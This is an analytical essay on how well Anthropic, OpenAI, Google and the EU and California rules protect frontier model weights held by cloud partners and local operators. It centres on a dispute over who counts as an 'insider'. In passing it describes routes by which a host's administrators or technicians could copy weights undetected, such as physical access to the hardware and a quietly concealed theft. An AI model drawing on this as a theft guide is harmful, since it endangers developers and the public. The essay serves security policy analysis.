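Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the policy did not cover this threat. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. For models at this level, he was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups.

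Clinton and Karnofsky could both be right. Anthropic may apply the same protections everywhere without having designed them to stop executives of the company that owns the building. Customers would then have Anthropic's word that the protections are the same everywhere, but no promise that they protect the weights from the host.

### Who counts as an insider?

The dispute is about whether a cloud company's staff are "insiders". In its policy, Anthropic promised to guard against basic insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. The promise did not cover sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. The policy did not specify whose employees these terms included.

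Habryka argued that "insiders" are people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. By that definition, Amazon's executives would be outsiders, and a team they sent would be a corporate espionage team of the kind Anthropic had promised to resist. Karnofsky thought "insider" naturally covered anyone with authorised access, and cited a supporting definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

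Habryka estimated that the broader definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, and that readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff would make up most of the group. He later said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to access to the systems instead.

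Habryka has the better case on the wording, because Anthropic attached its definitions of insiders to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners in a separate clause. Karnofsky's explanation also makes the exclusion a weaker defence. Most of a cloud company's executives and technicians presumably are not authorised to handle Claude's weights, so under his narrower definition they would not be sophisticated insiders.

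Habryka's claim about how easily a host could take the weights is less certain. Another participant in the discussion cited Amazon's Nitro System and a review in which NCC Group found no gaps in the system's protection against Amazon's own staff. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Nitro is good evidence that an administrator could not take the weights through software, but weaker evidence that a team with physical access to the machine would fail.

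Habryka thought the best remedy was an explicit exception for major cloud companies. Failing that, he suggested using a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for the next version to clarify or revise the text.

### What each reading would mean for a local operator

Neither man discussed partner-operated regions. The table shows how their definitions would apply to an operator such as S3NS or 21Vianet if it hosted a Claude model under the 2025 policy. The judgements are inferences, and Anthropic has not endorsed them.

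| Who takes the weights | Insiders are Anthropic's own people | Insiders are all who can access the systems | Insiders are those authorised to access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's administrator, acting alone | Probably covered by the promise | Excluded | Probably covered, unless authorised |
| A cleaner with no access to the systems | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered |
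| A team sent by the operator's management for profit | Covered, as corporate espionage | Probably excluded | Covered, unless the managers are authorised |
| The operator, on its government's orders | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The second definition would be the worst for a developer's customers. The operator's administrators have more access than anyone else in the region, and that access would exclude them from the promise. An operator could then add hundreds of custodians without Anthropic having to show that it could stop any of them.

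The last row does not depend on how "insider" is defined, because Anthropic separately excluded governments that target it through "insider compromise". A developer's main worry about 21Vianet or G42 is an order from the state, so Anthropic's promise would give little protection there even under Habryka's reading.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic replaced the 2025 text with version 3.0 in February 2026. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published under the new policy that month, the company explained that it had found the old lists of required controls "overly rigid". It kept the ASL-3 label to describe its stronger protections.

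Anthropic kept the disputed wording after the change. It still counts corporate espionage among the threats it protects against and excludes insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights. It repeats the old definition of a sophisticated insider without specifying whether a cloud company's staff can be one.

The February report lists Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, as available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service, and classes it as needing ASL-3 protections. But the report's appendix on weight security describes no controls on those companies' staff, no audits of their data centres and no requirement that they report a theft.

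The appendix names ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic, approval by a second employee before anyone accesses weights, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Several seem to describe Anthropic's own workplace. For example, only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, and only approved software can run on its employees' computers.

The rule on devices seems hard to reconcile with Bedrock, where Amazon's team runs the accounts that hold the models. Either Amazon's staff never log in to those systems, or the rule covers only the copies that Anthropic runs itself. The same question would arise with a local operator, whose administrators would use its own workstations.

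Another control prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's "security perimeter", which could help prevent careless copying. In a partner-operated region, the control's value would depend on where Anthropic drew the perimeter, because the operator might still own storage inside it.

Some of the missing information may exist but be unpublished. Anthropic removed one appendix and part of the description of the two-person rule for public safety reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also says the company may redact details about "organizations with whom we work". An unpublished contract could therefore require audits or quick notice of a theft, but customers cannot rely on terms they have not seen.

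The February report also covers Claude Gov, a version for American national-security agencies that runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need security clearances and must work from approved networks, and Anthropic does not monitor how they use the model. So Anthropic has already put closed weights in isolated regions where it can see less than usual. But Amazon still hosts the weights, and Anthropic's own government imposes the secrecy, so this does not show that Anthropic would accept a foreign operator on the same terms.

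### The August report and the October goals

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic's risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet stop either group and believes no other frontier developer can.

Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to defend as new computing capacity comes online at providers that are, in the blogger's paraphrase, "at uneven security maturity". It warned that stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers close easier routes, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers. The first warning would apply well to a new local operator with little experience of guarding a frontier model, although Anthropic was discussing providers in general.

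The list of ten controls was much the same as in February. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them, and ai.rud.is notes that readers cannot tell which six. The public therefore would not be able to tell a control with a hidden exception for partners from one without. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) objects more generally that precautions that leave out state attackers are no longer good enough, because Anthropic's newest internal model would be so valuable to a thief.

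The August report describes a security failure involving outside companies, in which no one took any weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Two weeks of unauthorised questions do limited damage, but a thief who spent that long inside an operator's storage system could copy the largest model many times.

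Anthropic's newest security goals address hosting more directly. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added physical security at data centres and security of the underlying computing platform to a list of planned improvements, "a strong majority" of which it aims to achieve by July 2027. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and makes more "bare-metal" deployments, in which a customer controls a whole machine without the provider's usual layer of software.

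Bare-metal machines would help against an operator's remote administrators, since Anthropic would install and run more of the software itself, but they would help less against technicians in the building. The roadmap goals appear to concern Anthropic's own sites first, and the public summary does not extend them to partners' sites. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

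After security incidents during model testing in 2026, Anthropic said it had set requirements for third parties that run its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. Those requirements apply to testers, and Anthropic has not publicly announced similar ones for companies that host its models.

### RAND's levels as a yardstick

Developers often state their security goals using RAND's five security levels, which allow outside hosts at level 3 but deny them access to the weights at level 4. Anthropic recommends protection roughly equal to level 4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research.

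However, Anthropic recommends this for the industry as a whole. Its own plan for the biological case is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The company says it cannot commit to the stricter recommendations alone, because if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic could therefore continue to let hosts serve a model that has reached the point where it thinks hosts should have no access.

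The recommendations also contain a partial answer to Habryka. Companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Such a regime could cover Google and Microsoft, but it might not cover a local operator that trains no frontier models. The operator's government would remain a threat unless it joined too.

### OpenAI, Google and the law

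OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires security controls, such as restricted access and regular outside audits, for models that reach its "High" capability level. These controls apply to OpenAI's security programme as a whole, and the framework does not appear to set separate terms for a copy on a partner's machines. OpenAI's plans for Delos and Stargate UAE therefore have no public security clause comparable to Anthropic's old one.

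The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels, from about level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professionals, to about level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The framework does not appear to explain how a partner that houses Gemini would meet these recommendations. Google's hosting documents at least describe the encryption on the customer's server.

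The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Developers that sign it agree to keep an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. A copy in a region run by S3NS would belong in that register, even though the code has no special rules for local operators.

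The code also calls for limits on physical access to data centres, background checks on employees and contractors who could obtain the weights, and independent reviews of the developer's security. A developer could hardly do all this for a copy at S3NS without the operator's help. But the code places these duties on the developer, which would have to pass them on to the operator by contract.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers an operator's staff whether or not they count as insiders. The law lets the developer choose the protections and does not require an audit of the host.

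The table compares the public requirements in these documents. "Silent" means no specific term on the point is apparent. Private contracts may go further.

| Document | Copies held by partners | Audits of the host | Notice of a theft at the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since replaced | Anthropic must document how they meet its standard | Only as part of that documentation | Silent in the partner clause |
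| Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 | Lists the partner clouds | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Silent | Outside audits of OpenAI's controls | Silent |
| Google's framework of September 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| EU code of practice | Covered by the register of locations | Independent reviews of the developer's security | The developer tells the EU's AI Office |
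| California's SB 53 | Silent | Silent | The developer tells the state, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |

Both sets of reporting deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. The European code then gives it five days to report a stolen model. California gives it 15 days to report a reportable incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. If an operator's administrator copied a model and the operator kept quiet, neither deadline would start, and the developer could comply with both sets of rules for years while someone else used its model.
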